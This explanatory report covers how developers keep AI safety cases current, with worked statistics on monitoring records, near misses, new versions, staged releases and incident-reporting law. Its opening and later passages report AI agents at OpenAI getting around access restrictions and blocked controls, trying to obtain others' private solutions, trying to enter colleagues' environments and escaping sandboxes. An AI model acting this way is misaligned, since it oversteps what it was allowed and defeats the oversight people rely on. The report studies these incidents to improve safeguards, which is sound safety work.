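OpenAI took many of these steps with a real model in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July, describes an internal model that was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to staff for limited, monitored use, and it behaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

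In one incident, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but participants in the public benchmark it was working on were asked to post theirs on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got around the restrictions on its access to the outside world. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries used it. In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and got around a control that had blocked its first attempt.

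OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as tasks went on, so it trained the model to remember them better during long tasks. It added a monitor that reads the session as a whole, whereas many existing controls judge one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

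To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had not observed "any serious circumvention of safeguards" since.

This is good incident handling, and the new tests are probably its most useful result. OpenAI says that improving the model on tests drawn from real incidents also led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures. The replays are weaker evidence because the set was small, it consisted of failures OpenAI already knew about, and the model doesn't always repeat its original action. If the model behaves well in a replay, the safeguards may not have been tested.

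The several weeks without a serious circumvention don't support any particular failure rate, because OpenAI doesn't report the number of sessions or the detection rate. If detection were perfect, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 in 333 with 1,000 sessions, but 1 in 33 with 100. OpenAI also kept adjusting the safeguards during those weeks to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so the record covers more than one version of them.

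Data from the same weeks could support the more modest claim that the model is safer than before. If 1 session in 50 had involved a serious circumvention before the pause, 150 clean sessions afterwards would be good evidence of improvement, because at the old rate there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. To make that argument, OpenAI would have to publish the earlier rate as well.

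The word "serious" also needs a definition. OpenAI's examples of low-severity actions that the new safeguards missed include a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but did no harm because it timed out. In another case, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments, and failed. The command might well count as a serious failure under the coding agent's definition, which includes actions that could easily have done real damage.

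Later events showed why a repair needs its own evidence that it works. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger safeguards, citing a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI paused training again because the upgrades made after that incident had proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The Hugging Face incident doesn't refute OpenAI's July account of its internal use, because the incident arose in a model evaluation.

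### What a near miss is evidence of

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but was stopped by a safeguard or by chance. It can be evidence both that the safeguards work and that danger is frequent, and a calculation shows how far it supports each conclusion.

Suppose the file server's log shows that the agent tried to write outside the project folder in 60 of 600,000 sessions, and the permission check stopped it every time. By the 3/n rule, the check fails in at most 5 per cent of attempts. Since attempts occur in 1 session in 10,000, harmful writes occur in at most 1 in 200,000. The rule would give the same upper bound for 600,000 sessions in which the agent never attempted such a write. The 60 near misses therefore don't change the bound, but they show that it depends on the check. If a customer switched the check off, harmful writes would occur in 1 session in 10,000,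 ten times the developer's limit.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has similarly measured near misses since 1979. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program* ranks events at American nuclear plants by how close they came to damaging a reactor core. After an event such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability that it would lead to core damage. If they find a faulty component, they calculate how much the fault increased that probability. NRC counts the fault as a precursor if the increase is at least 1 in 1,000,000. The events it lists for 2024 include an oil leak from a backup diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant, caused by a failed gasket.

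The method treats whatever failed as having failed, but it doesn't assume that whatever worked would work again. Each remaining safeguard keeps its ordinary probability of failure. The coding agent's developer could score near misses in the same way (the numbers are invented):

| Near miss | What prevented the harm | Chance of harm if it happened again | Events in a month | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
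| The agent tries to write outside the project folder | The permission check | At most 1 in 100 | 40 | At most 0.4 |
| The agent tries to delete the wrong files | The monitor | 1 in 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| The agent uses a password it found, which had just expired | Chance | 9 in 10 | 2 | 1.8 |

The two expired passwords account for more than half of the expected harm from all 62 events. A developer that just counted near misses would spend most of its time on the permission check.

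People tend to find near misses more reassuring than they should. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants rated the manager of a space mission, whose decisions were the same in every version of the story. They rated the manager about as highly when only luck had saved the mission as when it had gone smoothly, and lower when it had failed. In another experiment, people steering a simulated Mars rover took more risks if they knew about earlier near misses that had ended well. Later work by the same researchers found that people became more cautious when the account stressed how nearly a disaster had happened. An incident log should therefore record that a deletion failed "because the connection timed out", and not just that there was no damage.

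A fixed ratio is an unreliable way to predict serious accidents from near misses. In 1931, the American safety engineer H. W. Heinrich claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Critics object that nobody can check his original data, and that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Before the explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe, although a drop in slips and falls gave no information about the risk of an explosion.

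A ratio is more useful for events that share a cause. The agent broke an early instruction in seven long sessions, one of which ended in serious damage. This suggests that about 1 in 7 such lapses does serious harm, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from less than 1 per cent to 58 per cent. The developer can test its repair by checking whether such lapses become rarer, but it can't yet use them to predict the number of serious failures. They also provide no information about failures with other causes, such as misused passwords.

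### Flying on after the first 737 MAX crash

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators linked the crash to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. About a month after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, predicted at least 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the flaw, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). International Business Times reports that the FAA considered the measures already taken sufficient, and grounded the aircraft only after a second crash, five months after the first.

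The forecast was a rebutting defeater for any claim that the unrepaired aircraft met the usual safety target. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet would fly 432 million hours. Fifteen crashes in that time would be a rate about 35 times the target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

But a regulator that expects a repair within months also has to consider the risk until then. If 400 aircraft fly at the same rate for five months, they accumulate 500,000 hours, and the forecast implies about a 2 per cent chance of another crash in that time. Most of the 15 crashes were forecast for years later, when the fleet would be much larger.

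There is a reasonable argument for keeping a fleet in service while engineers repair a fault. Rushby cites a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Rushby's account relies on people reporting incidents promptly and investigating them dispassionately. But in the case of the 737 MAX, the House Transportation Committee found that the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements learned only after the first crash that Boeing had redesigned MCAS in 2016 to give it much more control over the aircraft.

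The second crash was evidence against the forecast. An event with roughly a 2 per cent chance could have occurred, but it is much more plausible that the FAA had underestimated the risk. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that the FAA had "rolled the dice". It may be fairer to say that even a 2 per cent chance of losing a full airliner in five months of flying is very high, and that the FAA had little reason to trust its estimate to within a factor of ten so soon after discovering the flaw.

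The coding agent's developer can do the same calculation before deciding whether to allow long sessions during the repair. About 67 long sessions start each day. If 1 in 2,000 fails and the repair takes two weeks, there is a 37 per cent chance of another serious failure in that time. An eight-hour limit would inconvenience customers in 0.3 per cent of sessions, so the developer should keep the limit until it has tested the repair.

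## Carrying the record over to a new version or a wider release

After the deletion of the billing records, the developer trains the agent to keep following early instructions and releases the result. The 600,000 sessions in that month's log all come from the old agent. If none of them count as evidence about the new one, the developer needs 15 incident-free days at 20,000 sessions a day to support the claim. A developer that replaces its agent every two weeks gets only 280,000 sessions from each version, which is too few to support the claim for any of them.

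An operating record comes from one version of a system and one operational profile, which is the mix of users, tasks and conditions the system meets in use. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, holds that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles driven. The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this is too strict. A small change can make a system radically less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, although it is difficult to calculate how much weight to give it.

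### How long a version lasts

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, said the pace of releases was still accelerating. If the coding agent's developer released a new version every 12 days, each version would get about 245,000 sessions, too few to support the claim. Google released its smaller models more slowly earlier in the year, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). At that rate, each version of the coding agent would get about 530,000 sessions, enough to support the claim even if the monitor catches only 60 per cent of failures.

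A new model doesn't always replace the last one. Customers can choose between four Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen, Argon, Carbon and Neon, although the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Google's announcement of Neon left Argon out of the line-up. Keeping old versions on sale lets their records grow, but it also divides the sessions between versions. If four versions of the coding agent shared 20,000 sessions a day equally, each would need 60 clean days to build the record that a single version could build in 15.

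The simplest remedy is to keep one version unchanged for several months and offer it to the customers a failure would harm most. For everyone else, the developer needs a way to reuse the old monitoring record.

### What the old record adds

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that an assessor's beliefs about the old version are too optimistic a starting point for the new one, even if the new version is certain to be at least as reliable.

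Suppose an assessor thinks the old agent is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 sessions or once in 1,000,000. If the same beliefs applied to the new agent, 10,000 sessions without a failure would practically rule out the higher rate. But the new agent may be better than the old one and still not good enough, which would make the problem harder to detect. Where the old agent would have failed once in 1,000 sessions, the new one might fail once in 20,000, and would then have a 61 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 sessions without a failure. The assessor's confidence that the new agent is good enough should then be about 62 per cent instead of nearly 100.

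Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to two versions. The assessor states how confident they are that the old version met its engineering goal, and how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. For the coding agent, let the goal be 1 failure in 1,000,000 sessions, with 90 per cent confidence that the old version met it, and let the confidence that the new version is no worse be 95 per cent. The old version has run for 300,000 clean sessions and the new one has not yet run at all. The least favourable way to fit these beliefs has three cases:

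| Case | Probability beforehand | Chance of 300,000 clean sessions on the old version | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions exactly meet the goal | 85% | 74% | 0.630 |
| Both are just over the limit of 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 5% | 0.005 |
| The old version almost never fails, and the new one is just over the limit | 5% | nearly 100% | 0.050 |

The new version satisfies the claim only in the top row, which accounts for 0.630 out of 0.685. The assessor can therefore be at least 92 per cent confident in the claim before any customer has used the new version. The old record has almost eliminated the case in which both versions are bad, but it is no evidence against the case in which the old version was good and the update made it bad.

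The result depends heavily on the confidence that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Confidence in the claim with no new sessions | New clean sessions needed for 95 per cent | Days at 20,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | none | 0 |
| 99% | 98% | none | 0 |
| 95% | 92% | 56,000 | 3 |
| 90% | 85% | 135,000 | 7 |
| 80% | 72% | 224,000 | 11 |

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If the new version is certain to be no worse, it needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is only 99 per cent confident of that, the new version needs about 19 million miles, and at 80 per cent it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The new version can need more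 miles because the assessor began with strong direct evidence that the old version met its goal, but has only a comparison for the new one. An assessor who can defend a direct belief about the new version should state it. For the coding agent, 90 per cent confidence that the new version meets the goal would reduce the requirement to 83,000 clean sessions, without any record from the old version.

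### When a longer record makes things worse

If the old version had run for 3 million clean sessions instead of 300,000, confidence in the new one would fall from 92 per cent to about 46. As in the earlier example of clustered failures, an agent that exactly meets its goal would be unlikely to produce such a long clean record, so the evidence favours an old version that almost never fails. In the least favourable case, the new version is over the limit when the old one almost never fails.

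Few assessors would believe that a nearly perfect old version makes a bad new one more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a worst case that implies this, and they treat an absurd worst case as a reason to check whether the assessor has left out something they know. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) supplies one such missing belief, called unconditional improvement. Under this belief, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one is the same however good or bad the old one was. More clean sessions on the old version then never reduce confidence in the new one.

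Until the new version has run, even an endless clean record on the old one cannot raise confidence in the claim above the assessor's confidence that the new version is an improvement. If the assessor is 95 per cent confident of that, the limit is 95 per cent. A week of 140,000 clean sessions on the new version raises the limit to about 98.5 per cent.

Unconditional improvement is easiest to defend when the developer adds a safeguard and changes nothing else. If the model stays the same and a new permission check refuses some of its commands, the agent should fail only in sessions where it would have failed anyway. The exceptions are errors in the check and refusals that cause harm, such as one that stops a database migration halfway. Retraining gives no such guarantee, because it can change the agent's behaviour on any task, including those it used to handle safely. Gains in speed or programming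 ability aren't evidence that an update made the agent safer.

For a retrained agent, confidence that the new version is no worse has to come from experience with earlier updates. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge, eight updates in a row that turned out no worse would justify 90 per cent confidence in the ninth, and reaching 99 per cent would take 98 in a row. The developer can gather more evidence by running both versions side by side and counting minor unauthorised actions, which are common enough to compare. If the old version produces 200 in 100,000 sessions and the new one 150, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1 per cent of the time. The developer must then argue that serious unauthorised actions become rarer along with minor ones.

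These methods also assume that the old version never failed, which isn't true of the agent that deleted the billing records. Salako and colleagues leave old versions with failures to future work, and warn that an assessment that starts afresh after a fix may be too optimistic if it ignores what the fault revealed. The agent lost track of an instruction it had received hours earlier, so the assessor should be less confident about every long session, including those that don't involve billing records. Carrying over the 599,999 good sessions but dropping the bad one because the fault was fixed would combine the weaknesses of both approaches.

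### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a new version to customers in stages. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how fast use can expand if safe operation in each stage has to justify the next. They call this approach confidence bootstrapping.

The calculation extends the earlier one for an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that a system is fault-free. There, the next period was as long as the last. Now suppose it is ten times as long. If q is the chance that a faulty system gets through the first period, it gets through both with probability q¹¹, and the probability that the next period is clean is

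(0.9 + 0.1q¹¹) / (0.9 + 0.1q)

The least favourable q is about 0.78, which gives 0.907/0.978, or about 93 per cent. So after 10,000 clean sessions, the assessor can be at least about 93 per cent confident that the next 100,000 will be clean. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior. The 3/n rule, which uses no prior, gives an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 sessions after the same record, and at that rate the next 100,000 sessions would contain about 30 failures.

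Bishop and colleagues reverse the calculation to find a "confidence horizon", the amount of future use for which the required confidence holds. With prior confidence of about 92 per cent and required confidence of 95 per cent, the horizon is five times past use. If monthly use is constant, two months without a failure justify another ten. If monthly use grows at a steady rate from zero, total use increases with the square of time. Past use and the horizon together are six times past use, and reaching that total takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long, so two months without a failure justify fewer than three more.

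In one of their examples, an operator runs five driverless vehicles in a restricted site for two years. If the fleet stayed that size, the horizon would then be ten years. If the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide how many customers to admit each week.

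A prior belief in fault-freeness suits the coding agent's permission check, but not the language model. For the model, the assessor might instead have 90 per cent confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000,000 sessions. If the release then expands from 10,000 sessions to the next 100,000, the assessor can have at least 84 per cent confidence of no failure, which is still useful. For an expansion from 100,000 to the next million, the figure is only about 34 per cent, because even an agent that exactly meets the goal will probably fail in a million sessions. Bishop and colleagues accept that their method is inadequate once a safe system has run long enough to have failures, and that a single early mishap destroys the confidence built up. The method is useful for the first weeks of a release, after which the developer has to go back to counting failures.

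The pilot customers also have to resemble the later ones. A developer that invites volunteers will mostly get enthusiasts with good backups, and their incident-free sessions are weak evidence of how the new version will perform at a bank with a twenty-year-old database. Choosing pilot customers at random from everyone due to receive the new version would fix most of this problem, though the pilot would then include some of the customers a failure would harm most.

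Somebody has to bear the risk of the early stages. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that developers of machine learning systems may be unable to show before release that the first product is safe enough for its whole life. The paper would allow release if the expected level of safety is acceptable, even with a real chance that the risk turns out higher, as long as feedback from use reduces the uncertainty quickly. This is reasonable for the coding agent if customers know they are in a pilot and the developer keeps their files recoverable. It's harder to justify on a public road, where pedestrians haven't agreed to take part.

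### The same model in different use

The record can also stop applying even if the model hasn't changed. If the developer connects the agent to customers' email, the old log contains no sessions in which the agent could have deleted a message. If hobbyists without backups start using it, mistakes that used to be minor become serious. Longer tasks raise the failure rate per session even if the failure rate per command stays the same. An agent that issues one disastrous command in a million fails in 1 session in 100,000 when sessions average 10 commands, and in 1 in 25,000 when they average 40.

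Salako and colleagues write the overall failure rate as a sum over types of demand. Each type contributes its share of use multiplied by its own failure rate. If only the shares change, the developer can reweight the old record. Suppose the agent has run for 2 million sessions with 9 serious unauthorised actions, and a new partnership will raise the share of database work from 5 to 25 per cent:

| Type of use | Sessions | Failures | Failures per 100,000 | Contribution at the old shares | Contribution at the new shares |
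|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary editing | 1,900,000 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.95 × 0.21 = 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.21 = 0.16 |
| Database work | 100,000 | 5 | 5.00 | 0.05 × 5.00 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 5.00 = 1.25 |
| All use | 2,000,000 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.41 |

The old record supports the claim, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.8 in 100,000. After the partnership, the best estimate is 1.4 in 100,000, so the claim is probably false, even though the model has not changed. The estimate is also more uncertain, because it now depends mostly on five failures. Using the upper limit for each type gives about 3 in 100,000.

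Reweighting fails for a type of use that isn't in the record. If 1 per cent of sessions will use a new tool, the log can't rule out a failure in every one of them, so the limit for the whole service rises to about 1 in 100. Reweighting also fails if the sessions within a type change. "Database work" may have meant reading tables for the old customers and moving them for the new ones. Narrower types help with this but leave less evidence for each. If 300,000 clean sessions are spread evenly over ten types, each type has a limit of only 1 in 10,000.

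The developer can reweight only by categories that it recorded at the time. In Salako and Muhammad's example of a driverless car, each log entry is tagged with the software version and the driving conditions, such as dry daytime driving in a city at 10 to 15 metres a second. For the coding agent, the tags would cover the version, the tools available, the kind of customer, the kind of task and the length of the session.

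If the developer can't estimate a rate for each type, it may still have reason to think that the new mix is no harder than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the two-version method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In its invented example, difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car already has 200 clean summer scenarios, those thousand raise confidence in the claim from 84 to 90 per cent, and further winter driving adds little. The drop in difficult scenarios makes the assessor's 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous plausible, but the paper gives no formula for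 deriving that figure from the drop, so an assessor would have to defend it separately.

### Approving changes in advance or by comparison

Regulators have long accepted arguments that a new product is as safe as an old one. The FDA clears many medical devices as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, and French railway law requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent". Littlewood and colleagues found that nobody seemed to have expressed these rules mathematically, so the rules don't specify how confident an assessor has to be.

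Two newer arrangements deal with AI systems that change often. In the United States, the maker of a medical AI product can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, what results each must achieve, and what risks each could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without applying again. A change that the plan doesn't cover may need a new application.

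Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, has lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. A model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause serious harm. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. A qualifying model does not, for example, need independent external evaluation.

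The American plan sets the tests before anyone has seen the results, so the maker can't lower the pass mark for a disappointing update. But it suits only changes the maker can foresee, and a company training a new general-purpose model often can't predict what the model will be able to do. The European provision doesn't require such a prediction, but the company makes the comparison itself, after the model is finished, and has a reason to want a favourable result. The provision is also likely to help cheaper versions of existing models more than new flagships, which score higher almost by definition.

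Neither arrangement can replace an operating record for the coding agent. A model with the same capability scores as its predecessor may be more likely to try to get round a restriction, and a small set of tests may not reveal this. If each version is allowed to be 10 per cent more likely to fail than the one before, after ten updates the agent could be 2.6 times as likely to fail as the original. The developer should therefore compare every version with the same reference.

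The developer could write its own change plan even if no regulator asks for one. The plan might allow retraining for the same kinds of task, and exclude new tools and new groups of customers. Each new version would have to pass replays of the riskiest old sessions and then handle 5 per cent of sessions for a week alongside the old version. That comes to 7,000 sessions, which by themselves support a limit of only about 1 in 2,300. Their main use is to catch a much worse version before it handles the other 95 per cent of sessions.

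## Keeping the case current: triggers, deadlines and who decides

A change plan covers the developer's planned changes, but customers also find new uses for the coding agent, and attackers find new ways to mislead it. Someone has to notice when these changes make the safety case out of date, and someone needs the authority to restrict the agent before anyone has revised the case.

### Owners, versions and the power to stop

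Each indicator needs a named owner who reports its value on a fixed date and whose pay doesn't depend on that value. A missing value should count as crossing the threshold. If nobody plants test violations in June, for example, the developer doesn't know June's detection rate and can't work out what upper limit on the violation rate the month's clean sessions support.

Each version of the safety case needs a date, a list of the software versions it covers, the definitions and thresholds then in force, and the name of whoever approved it. The developer should also keep old versions. After the agent deleted the billing records, investigators would want to know whether anyone had considered overnight sessions before allowing them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that records of approvals, assumptions and design changes can show whether a management decision contributed to an incident.

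The developer also needs a list of events that force a review. For the coding agent it might look like this (the deadlines are invented):

| Event | Deadline for a first decision | What the person on duty can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed serious unauthorised action | 1 hour | Stop sessions of the same kind |
| An indicator crosses its threshold, or its value doesn't arrive | 1 working day | Stop adding customers |
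| A new version, tool or group of customers | Before release | Hold the release |
| A serious failure in a similar product | 3 working days | Order a search of the logs |
| Three months without a review | End of the quarter | Call a review |

The quarterly review is there to catch slow changes that no indicator measures.

One person should be able to stop the agent, but resuming should take the agreement of several. An unnecessary stop usually delays customers by a few hours, while a delay in stopping the agent may mean that one of them loses a database. Stopping an agent can take hours even after monitoring detects a problem. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an agent in training at OpenAI used a gap in its network settings on 20 September to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring detected this within 15 minutes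 and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The coding agent would run about 2,100 sessions in that time.

OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. People still need time to decide whether to give that order, so a developer should decide in advance which alerts justify cutting off output before investigating.

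### What the law requires

Most of the new rules on AI incidents require a developer to file a report, but few require it to reconsider why it thinks its system is safe.

The EU AI Act does require this for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 9, the provider must also use these data in a risk assessment that it keeps up to date. The Act doesn't mention safety cases, but a provider that maintains one will already have done much of this work. Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents, but not near misses. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days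 otherwise.

None of this applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, which don't include general-purpose coding. The later date is for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

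The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which would apply to the developer if it had trained such a model itself. The European Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that comply by signing the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice give the AI Office a report on each model, including a justification for accepting the model's risks. They must update the report, and in effect revise their argument, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification.

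OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets the code and California's law, gives three examples of such a change: further training alters the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations increase the risk, or a serious incident occurs. OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code.

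The exception for unchanged capabilities is a weak point. When database work grew from 5 to 25 per cent of the coding agent's sessions, the agent probably broke its limit without becoming more capable. OpenAI's rule about new uses should cover a change like that, but only if somebody notices it. Regular reviews are most valuable for finding changes that nobody has noticed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the code's own deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The company must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every 4 weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Its reports must include the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective action.

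In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from 1 January 2027 and cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Sidhu and colleagues note that New York adopted California's definition of an incident, which covers four events:

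- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The deletion of the billing records fits none of these descriptions. Twelve confirmed failures in 600,000 sessions would not fit them either, even though those failures would refute the developer's claim. For comparison, OpenAI's framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a systemic risk. A developer that reviewed its safety case only when it had to file a report could rely on a false claim for years.

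SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The yearly review covers a developer's general policy, not the safety case for a particular model.

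Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Whether an audit improves the safety argument will depend on whether the auditors examine the argument or only check that the company followed its procedures.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Revise the argument or file a report? |
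|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | New monitoring data | Throughout the system's life | Revise the risk assessment |
| | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | File a report |
| EU code of practice | Something materially undermines the justification | No fixed number of days in OpenAI's framework | Revise the argument |
| | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, then every 4 weeks | File reports |
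| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | File a report |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | File a report |
| Illinois, SB 315, audits from 2028 | The calendar | Every year | Undergo an audit |

### What companies promise

Companies' own frameworks could cover failures that are too small for these laws but large enough to refute a claim. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework said that its "safety cases and mitigations may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave this statement half marks and identified it as the most explicit one about checking that safeguards still work. The statement commits the company to very little because it doesn't specify what finding would make an update necessary.

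Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives monitoring data a role in judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. The company considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were. But a new version of a released model needs a full reassessment only if its capabilities have risen and the company believes the rise could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. So a retrained coding agent that was more inclined to get round restrictions, but no more capable, wouldn't need a full reassessment.

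OpenAI's framework comes closer to a maintained safety case. Before release, the company records why each model's risks are acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions are defeaters, and they would be more useful with numerical thresholds, since people who want to keep a product on sale can argue at length about whether a change is "material".

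In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to wider use. Staff use is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal chat and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI re-examines the alerts from staff use before releasing its most capable models, to see whether their behaviour has changed. The record of use by a few thousand employees thus becomes evidence for the decision on public release. After public release, OpenAI relies on investigations and on the updates described above.

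The companies differ in how clearly they identify who decides. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The committee seems to use its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay of models, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves Google DeepMind's model releases. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework for not establishing who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

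*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

Anthropic scored 64 per cent for monitoring a model's capabilities, and Cohere scored zero. Scores for checking that safeguards still work were lower. Anthropic and OpenAI led with 43 per cent, and six companies got 10 per cent or less. Nine of the 12 companies got 10 per cent or less for having a process to identify new kinds of risk after release.

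The assessment mainly criticizes the commitments for being too vague for anyone to tell when a company has to act. Most companies set thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful", and none set a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as the share of attacks that may succeed. Many used phrases like "may consider" even for pausing development. Anthropic came closest to setting a safety performance indicator. For models that needed its stricter safeguards, it had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was within the accepted range, and then review performance regularly.

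These scores measure what companies had written, and companies may do more than that. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also published new frameworks since then. Still, outsiders can't hold a company to a threshold it hasn't published.

### Who checks the developer's reading

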